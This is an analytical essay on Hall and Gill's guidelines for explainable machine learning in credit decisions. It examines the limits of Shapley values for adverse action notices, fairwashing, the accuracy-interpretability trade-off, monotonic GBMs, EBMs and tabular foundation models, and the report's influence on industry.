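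The laws that require adverse action notices cover many decisions about credit, insurance and employment. In the short *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019), Hall, Gill and Nicholas Schmidt of the firm BLDS assume that a lender using machine learning still has to explain its decisions in these notices. They think Shapley values are a convenient way to rank the inputs.

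For the invented applicant, the lender would keep the contributions that raised the risk, rank the late payment (0.35) above low savings (0.15), convert this ranking into reason codes, and use the codes to write a notice. Hall and colleagues say only that this could "potentially" produce notices, and add that their text isn't legal advice.

The caution is justified because the ranking depends on the baseline. In the max-points-lost example, an applicant lost 60 points for late payments, 40 for low savings and 15 for a short credit history compared with the ideal customer. Suppose the average applicant loses 50, 10 and 15 points on the same inputs. Shapley values measure the difference from the average, so the contributions become 10, 30 and 0. Low savings are now the main reason, and the short credit history contributes nothing. Both rankings are correct, but the first explains why the applicant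 scored below the ideal and the second why the applicant scored below average. A lender needs to decide which of these its notice should explain.

A Shapley value can also give weight to an input that made no difference to a customer's prediction. Imagine a tree that predicts a risk of 0.70 for anyone with a late payment. It looks at savings only for people who paid on time, predicting 0.40 if their savings are low and 0 if they are high. Half of all customers paid late, half have low savings, and the two are unrelated, so the average prediction is 0.45. For a customer with a late payment and low savings, the Shapley values are 0.20 for the late payment and 0.05 for low savings, even though the predicted risk would be 0.70 with any amount of savings.

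Hall and colleagues found the same effect in a small decision tree trained on the credit card data, where Shapley values gave weight to inputs that weren't on a high-risk customer's path. They consider this an advantage because another tree trained on similar data might well have tested those inputs, so including them should keep notices consistent across models. That is a reasonable aim for a lender, but the applicant wants to know why this particular model made its decision, and low savings were not a reason in that applicant's case.

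*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) goes further and proves that a relevant input can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a value above zero. An input is relevant here if it appears in at least one minimal set of conditions that guarantees the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. These proofs show that misleading rankings exist, but not how common they are in credit models. The *Refutation* leaves the distribution of the problem across functions to later research.

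### How exact is an exact method?

Hall and Gill describe Shapley values as "an exact method with strong theoretical guarantees". The arithmetic is exact once someone has chosen the value function $v(S)$, but the guarantees don't determine that choice. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues distinguish two versions of $v(S)$ and argue that both have serious faults.

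The conditional version, used in Lundberg and Lee's definition, accounts for the relationships between inputs. To leave out the number of bathrooms in a tiny house, it averages over the numbers that tiny houses have. The interventional version draws the number from any house, so its average includes some predictions for a tiny house with eight bathrooms. According to Kumar and colleagues, Kernel SHAP is meant to compute the conditional version but computes the interventional one, because it treats inputs as independent. The original Tree SHAP estimates the conditional version from the training rows in each branch. Two lenders could therefore both say they use SHAP and give the same applicant different reasons.

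Duplicated information distorts the conditional version. In the example of the applicant with the late payment and low savings, adding an exact copy of the savings figure as a third input leaves the predictions unchanged. But it raises the late payment's share from 0.35 to 0.367 and lowers the total for savings from 0.15 to 0.133, or 0.067 for each copy. Another input worth 0.10 would have ranked below savings before, but would now rank above either copy.

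The conditional version can also credit an input that the model ignores, if it is correlated with one that the model uses. Some researchers want this, because crediting race could expose a model that uses postal codes as a stand-in for it. Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly, who defend the interventional version, find it paradoxical to credit an input that has no effect on the output. Their version never does so, but it relies on unrealistic rows, as partial dependence does.

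Christopher Frye and colleagues propose a different fix, asymmetric Shapley values, which count only orderings that put causes before their effects. If one input is just a consequence of another, it gets no credit and no longer reduces the other's share. Kumar and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about causes. But for a lender, relying on that knowledge may be better than splitting credit arbitrarily, since the analyst at least has to state the causal assumption.

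*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributing a prediction to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, and recommends attributing it to groups of inputs instead. Treating the two copies of savings as one input restores the original shares of 0.35 and 0.15. Real inputs are rarely exact copies, so someone still has to decide which ones to group.

Kumar and colleagues also criticize how Shapley values handle interactions. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. Inputs of 10 and 0.1 would each get half of the product. This objection seems weaker than the others. Setting either input to its average of zero would make the prediction zero, which is a good reason for equal shares.

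### What an applicant should change

People who receive an adverse action notice often want to know how to get a better result next time, and Shapley values are a poor guide to this. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ averages 0 with a variance of 1. The average score is 0. A person with $x = 1$ scores 2, which is the highest possible score, so any change in $x$ would lower it. The Shapley value of $x$ for this person is +2, which could wrongly suggest that a higher $x$ would be better.

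Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version. Their theorem covers every method whose contributions add up to the difference from a baseline and which, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, treats each function on its own. SHAP is one such method. Suppose an analyst sees only the contributions and has to say whether raising an input would raise or lower the prediction. If the model could be any of a wide range of functions, no rule for reading the contributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing. In their notation,

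$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and an analyst who ignored the model and tossed a coin would achieve equality.

The proof works because the contribution depends on the model's behaviour far from the applicant. Even if a small increase in this applicant's savings lowers the predicted risk in one model and raises it in another, Bilodeau and colleagues can make the models' Shapley values identical by adjusting both models' predictions for people with very different savings.

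A worst-case guarantee is weak evidence about typical models, so they also ran experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and compared SHAP's results with what happened when they changed one input slightly. SHAP was about as accurate as random guessing. On simple tabular data, LIME and other local methods could do better, which, for this task, reverses Hall and Gill's order of preference.

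Hall and Gill's advice is better than this might suggest. They recommend pairing Shapley values with LIME because LIME shows local trends and Shapley values don't. And if a lender uses a monotonic GBM, the analyst knows the direction of any change in risk and has to guess only its size. For example, risk might fall sharply at $10,000 in savings and be flat below that. An applicant with $2,000 would then gain nothing by saving another $2,000, however large the Shapley value for savings.

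As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then running the model many times with different values. Varying a single input this way produces an ICE curve. A lender that wants to tell applicants what would help should therefore calculate ICE curves as well as Shapley values.

### Explanation without trust

The credit card GBM that relied too heavily on PAY_0 shows another limit. Hall and colleagues found the fault by combining Shapley values with residuals, the gaps between predictions and outcomes. Shapley values, aggregated over all customers, showed how much the model depended on PAY_0, and residuals showed the large errors that resulted.

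The residuals revealed that the GBM was unreliable. Shapley values alone would probably have reassured a credit analyst, because it makes sense for a recent late payment to predict default. By the test in Hall and Gill's own tables, that agreement with domain knowledge should have increased trust. Kumar and colleagues cite field research in which managers judged a model useful because its list of important inputs matched their intuitions. They also cite a survey of data scientists, many of whom misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready.

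Using explanations to make a biased model look fair is known as fairwashing. Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but made unbiased predictions on the unrealistic rows that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations hid the discrimination. Hall and colleagues respond with four guidelines: use explanations for understanding, learn how people abuse them, check surrogate models against more direct methods, and use highly interpretable models for critical decisions.

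They add that explanation is "not a frontline fairness tool". US lenders can't use attributes such as race in their models, so race has no contribution to calculate directly. The guidelines recommend testing outcomes instead. In a monotonic GBM trained on the credit card data, women received favourable predictions 0.89 times as often as men, which passes the common four-fifths rule. But among customers predicted to repay, women defaulted 0.79 times as often as men, so men may have been getting credit that should have gone to women. Shapley values explain predictions, not errors, so they could not have revealed this disparity. Hall and colleagues would use them after testing outcomes, averaging them within each group to find which inputs do the most harm.

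## The accuracy trade-off and the report's influence on industry

Hall and colleagues recommend highly interpretable models for critical decisions, but Hall and Gill reversed their position between the report's two editions on whether interpretability reduces accuracy. In 2018, they wrote that the complexity that makes models accurate also makes them hard to understand. They called this "a fundamental trade-off" and said that more accuracy "almost always comes at the expense of interpretability". In 2019, they wrote that the trade-off "has been broken (and maybe it never really existed)".

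### The 2018 case for approximate explanations

In the first edition, Hall and Gill accepted the trade-off but argued that complex models could still be the better choice. A linear model can be explained exactly but is less accurate than a machine learning model, which can be explained only approximately. They thought the approximate explanation of the more accurate model could be worth as much or more, and illustrated this with a drawing of customers' purchases at different ages.

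Suppose customers aged 20, 40 and 60 make 2, 10 and 2 purchases a year, with equal numbers of customers at each age. The best straight line is flat, at about 4.7 purchases. It can be explained exactly, but the explanation is useless because it is only that age has no effect on the prediction. A GBM could predict all three values correctly, and an analyst might summarize it by saying that purchases rise by about 0.4 for each year of age until 40 and then fall at the same rate. That summary may be a little wrong at 33, but a marketing manager would learn far more about the customers from it.

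This is a good argument for someone who wants to learn about customers, but a weaker one for a rejected loan applicant, who needs the true reason for one decision and gains little from the model's accuracy about borrowers in general. It also doesn't account for models that can fit a curve and still be readable. With age as the only input, the analyst could explain the GBM exactly by plotting its prediction at every age.

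Hall and Gill kept the drawings and the argument in their 2019 section on surrogate models. The argument is hard to reconcile with their new opening, because if simple models were just as accurate, nobody would need to settle for approximate explanations.

### Rudin's argument

A footnote supports the new opening by citing *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. When data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, as in credit records, simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

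Part of the evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and reprocessing it. Its most accurate models were simple and had few inputs. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues entered an interpretable additive model instead and won a prize. According to Rudin, interpretable and black-box models performed equally well on FICO's data.

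The paper's best-known example is less convincing. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin reports that three rules based on age, sex and past offences were equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. This is a strong argument against buying COMPAS, especially since typing errors in 1% of entries would put at least one mistake on about 73% of its forms. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match a well-trained GBM. Rudin relies on other studies for that comparison, and they found that standard and interpretable machine learning predict reoffending about equally well.

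Rudin also objects to post hoc explanations themselves. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it could replace the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and nobody knows which explanations to believe. This objection applies most directly to surrogates. Shapley values are computed from the complex model's own predictions and aren't meant to replace the model, but Rudin would prefer to call results like these "summaries of predictions".

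The claim that the trade-off "has been broken" could mean that interpretable models are now as accurate as any others, or that new tools let people understand complex models. Rudin supports the first claim for structured data and rejects the second for high-stakes decisions. Hall and Gill make both. Six of their 24 tables cover interpretable models, and 11 cover ways to visualize or explain models. They introduce those 11 with the words "no more black boxes!"

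Hall and Gill's practical advice is closer to Rudin's than this suggests. They tell readers to start with an interpretable model when the stakes are high and to add explanations to it. According to *No silver bullet*, the added explanations help because people who read an interpretable model can still come away with explanations full of unnecessary conditions. For example, an applicant's path through a decision tree might include a test of savings even though their late payment alone was enough for a refusal. For decision trees and lists of rules, software can quickly find the conditions that mattered.

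Hall and Gill are also more careful later in the second edition, where they say that newer interpretable models carry "a minimal accuracy penalty, if any at all". But they give no accuracy comparison, so a lender can't tell how small the penalty is. One of Rudin's policy proposals would require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Even one such table would have made the second edition much more persuasive.

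### Models that might close the gap

Monotonic GBMs are the most practical of the newer models for lenders, because the common GBM libraries can already train them. Suppose a lender requires that predicted risk never rise as savings increase. While building a tree, the algorithm considers a split at $5,000 in savings and finds an average risk of 0.30 below that amount and 0.20 above it. It may use this split, but it would have to reject one that gave the higher average to people with more savings.

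Hall and Gill describe only this rule, which doesn't guarantee monotonicity by itself. The tree might next split the low-savings group by payment history, with a risk of 0.10 for people who paid on time and 0.50 for people who paid late, and not split the high-savings group. Someone who paid on time would then have a predicted risk of 0.10 with low savings and 0.20 with high savings. XGBoost prevents this by using the midpoint between the first split's two predictions, 0.25, as a limit for the rest of the tree. Later predictions can't fall below 0.25 for the low-savings group or rise above it for the high-savings group. Every tree is then monotonic in savings, so the sum of the trees is too.

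The example also shows where the accuracy penalty comes from. This tree has to assign a risk of 0.25 to low savers who paid on time, when their true rate is 0.10. Later trees can correct some of the error, but not always all of it.

Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) restrict something else, the number of inputs that can act together. An EBM that predicts a probability of default $p$ has the form

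$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

The algorithm takes the inputs in turn and, for each one, adds a small tree that uses only that input to correct the current errors. After many rounds, it combines all the trees for savings into one curve, $f_j$, and does the same for every other input. It then looks for pairs of inputs that interact strongly and fits a surface, $f_{jk}$, to each.

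For an invented applicant, the baseline is −1.5, a late payment adds 1.6, low savings add 0.4 and the combination of the two adds 0.2. The total is 0.7, which corresponds to a default probability of 67%. These numbers are the model's actual calculation, so the explanation doesn't rely on a surrogate that could be wrong. The curves don't have to be monotonic, and a regulator might object to one that turns upwards at high savings, but the lender would at least see it. Hall and Gill mention EBMs in their list of white-box models and link to the software, but don't give them a separate table.

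Equifax's NeuroDecision is Hall and Gill's only commercial example of a more accurate model that still produces reasons for its scores. They describe it as a neural network with "simple constraints" but don't explain them. One general method of constraining a network is to allow only positive weights on every path from an input to the output, and only increasing functions in between, so that raising the input can never lower the score. The Equifax post that Hall and Gill cite for NeuroDecision's accuracy is titled "Approve More Business Customers". They say only that the model "could" also lead to more lending to people with no credit history.

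### The multiplicity of good models

Breiman pointed out that many models can fit the same data equally well. Hall and Gill illustrate this with two drawings in which every point on a surface is a possible model and the height is its error. A linear model's surface is a bowl with one lowest point. A complex model's surface has many valleys of similar depth, and retraining on slightly different data can lead to a different valley. One model might then predict default mostly from income and the next, equally accurate, mostly from the interest rate, so the lender would give the same applicant different reasons.

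The contrast is less sharp when inputs are correlated, because a linear model's error surface can then be almost flat in one direction. In the credit card data, an analyst could probably move some weight from PAY_2 to PAY_3 with little effect on accuracy, and this could change the order of the reasons reported for an applicant.

In 2018, Hall and Gill told readers to use several explanation techniques and look for results that hold across several models. In 2019, they called constrained, interpretable models "probably your best bet" for stability. They also said that a lender with many accurate models to choose from may find one that is also fair and easy to explain.

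Rudin develops this into a reason to expect accurate simple models. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within some tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best model's:

$$R(\epsilon) = \{\, f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $L$ is the error and $f^*$ is the best available model, such as a GBM. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model people can read. Rudin offers this as a theory and warns that the readable model may be hard to find. For example, the three rules that matched COMPAS came from an algorithm that searches an enormous number of possible rule lists.

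The argument also depends on how accurate $f^*$ is. Suppose a GBM has an error of 0.170 and a lender tolerates 0.010 more. The limit is then 0.180, so an EBM with an error of 0.176 qualifies. If someone develops a model with an error of 0.160, the limit drops to 0.170 and the EBM no longer qualifies, even though its error hasn't changed.

### Measured accuracy

For monotonic GBMs in credit, the evidence mostly supports the 2019 claim. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) compared GBMs with and without the constraint on five public credit datasets, using three software libraries. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The constraint typically reduced AUC by 0–2.9%. On the two largest datasets, with about 150,000 and one million loans, the loss was around 0.1–0.2%. On a dataset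 of German borrowers, the constraint improved the results of one library, CatBoost.

On the two largest datasets, the constraints covered at most about 60% of the inputs, so those models weren't fully monotonic. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, also worsened by more than 10% in some cases. That matters little to a lender that only ranks applicants, but a lender that sets interest rates from the probabilities could lose money.

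EBMs have a less consistent record. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls them competitive with XGBoost and random forests, on the basis of a few standard datasets in the documentation of the EBM software itself. *TabArena* (2025), a much broader benchmark, ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. One of its leaderboards has these ratings:

| Settings | EBM | LightGBM | CatBoost |
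|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1202 | 1206 | 1432 |
| Tuned | 1236 | 1450 | 1475 |
| Tuned and combined with other versions of the same model | 1292 | 1532 | 1489 |

At default settings, the EBM is level with LightGBM. After tuning and combining, LightGBM leads by 240 Elo points, so the EBM would be expected to win only about one comparison in five. Elo ignores the size of each win, but *TabArena* also reports how far each model's error was from the best result on each dataset. The average gap was 14.4% for the best version of the EBM and 8.3% for the best version of LightGBM. The benchmark therefore shows an accuracy penalty for the EBM that comparisons at default settings can miss.

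Other interpretable designs come closer. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its interpretable neural network matched XGBoost on two datasets and did slightly worse on three others. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model of the same general form as an EBM on 300 datasets. Without tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. *Rethinking GA2Ms* also cites an earlier comparison on 20 datasets, in which Kruschel and colleagues found seven additive models competitive with five black boxes.

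However, the new model is harder to read than an EBM because it includes every possible pair of inputs. A lender with 20 inputs would have 190 surfaces to inspect as well as 20 curves.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also found that additive models may lose less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data. They removed a whole region of each dataset from training and tested the models on that region, much as a lender might meet a new kind of borrower. On 22 datasets, their additive model's R² fell by 0.25 less on average than LightGBM's. Two datasets account for more than half of that difference, and the median difference is about 0.12, but the additive model's R² fell less on 18 of the 22. They chose the regions to be hard to predict and left out datasets on which both models failed, so the size of the advantage in ordinary lending is uncertain.

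Meanwhile, the best black boxes have improved. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of tables. It can make predictions from a lender's records without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the TabPFN-3.5 model has an Elo of 1866 on the 51 TabArena datasets, against 1382 for tuned CatBoost and 1362 for tuned LightGBM. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on another foundation model, gives TabPFN-3.5 almost the same rating, 1859, so the result doesn't rest on tests by TabPFN-3.5's own developers.

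The gains are smaller when measured as accuracy. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage over GBMs at 2–4 percentage points. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost across 49 datasets. The advantage extends to lending. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), an earlier version, TabPFN-3, beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers default and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much the lender loses when they do.

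These models are also much harder to interpret than a GBM. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), which describes itself as the first study of TabPFN's internal workings, found some recognizable steps in the model's calculations, but nothing close to a list of reasons for a refusal. The trade-off that Hall and Gill declared broken in 2019 is therefore larger in 2026 for a lender that wants the most accurate model available. A lender with a lot of data that was going to use a GBM anyway still loses very little accuracy by making it monotonic.

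### Influence on industry

The report's clearest influence is on H2O.ai's own product. Hall and Gill thank six colleagues for their efforts to "turn the ideas in this book into enterprise software". The product also influenced the report, since the tools in the 2017 booklet came before the first edition. H2O.ai still uses that booklet in its documentation, though this doesn't show how many customers follow it.

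Hall and his colleagues also taught the techniques at FAT* 2018, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and in 2019 at the industry conferences Strata and GTC. These sessions, Dataiku's free copies and the public code brought the advice to many data scientists, but that doesn't show what their employers did with it.

Hu and colleagues at Wells Fargo tested K-LIME and proposed an alternative, which H2O.ai later added to Driverless AI. This is the best evidence that a bank engaged with the work, though the team was responding to K-LIME rather than to the report's broader advice.

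Hall and Gill wrote in 2019 that financial firms were already using tools like theirs to document and validate models, but cited no source. Later evidence shows that such tools became common. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the most common explanation methods among UK financial firms were measures of input importance and Shapley values. That matches the report's advice, but firms had a more direct reason to choose Shapley values, since free GBM libraries could already calculate them quickly.

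In a 2022 study, the research organization FinRegLab and Stanford researchers tested explanation tools from seven companies, including H2O.ai, on credit models. Some tools could reliably identify the inputs behind a decision, but no tool was best at every regulatory task.

Regulation had created demand for these tools before the report's first edition appeared in 2018. In SR 11-7, issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve asked banks to document their models, check that the design was sound, compare predictions with outcomes and have people independent of the developers challenge the results. A bank that wanted to replace a linear model with a GBM needed a way to meet these requirements regardless of the report. Other researchers had also developed most of the techniques, including LIME, Shapley values for models, partial dependence and ICE. The report contributed by collecting and rating them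 and explaining them to people who work in regulated companies, but the effect of this is hard to separate from that of the free software.

Hall later gave explanation a smaller role. *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (2023), which he wrote with James Curtis and Parul Pandey, begins with how organizations should manage risk and treats explanation as one safeguard alongside debugging, bias testing and security.
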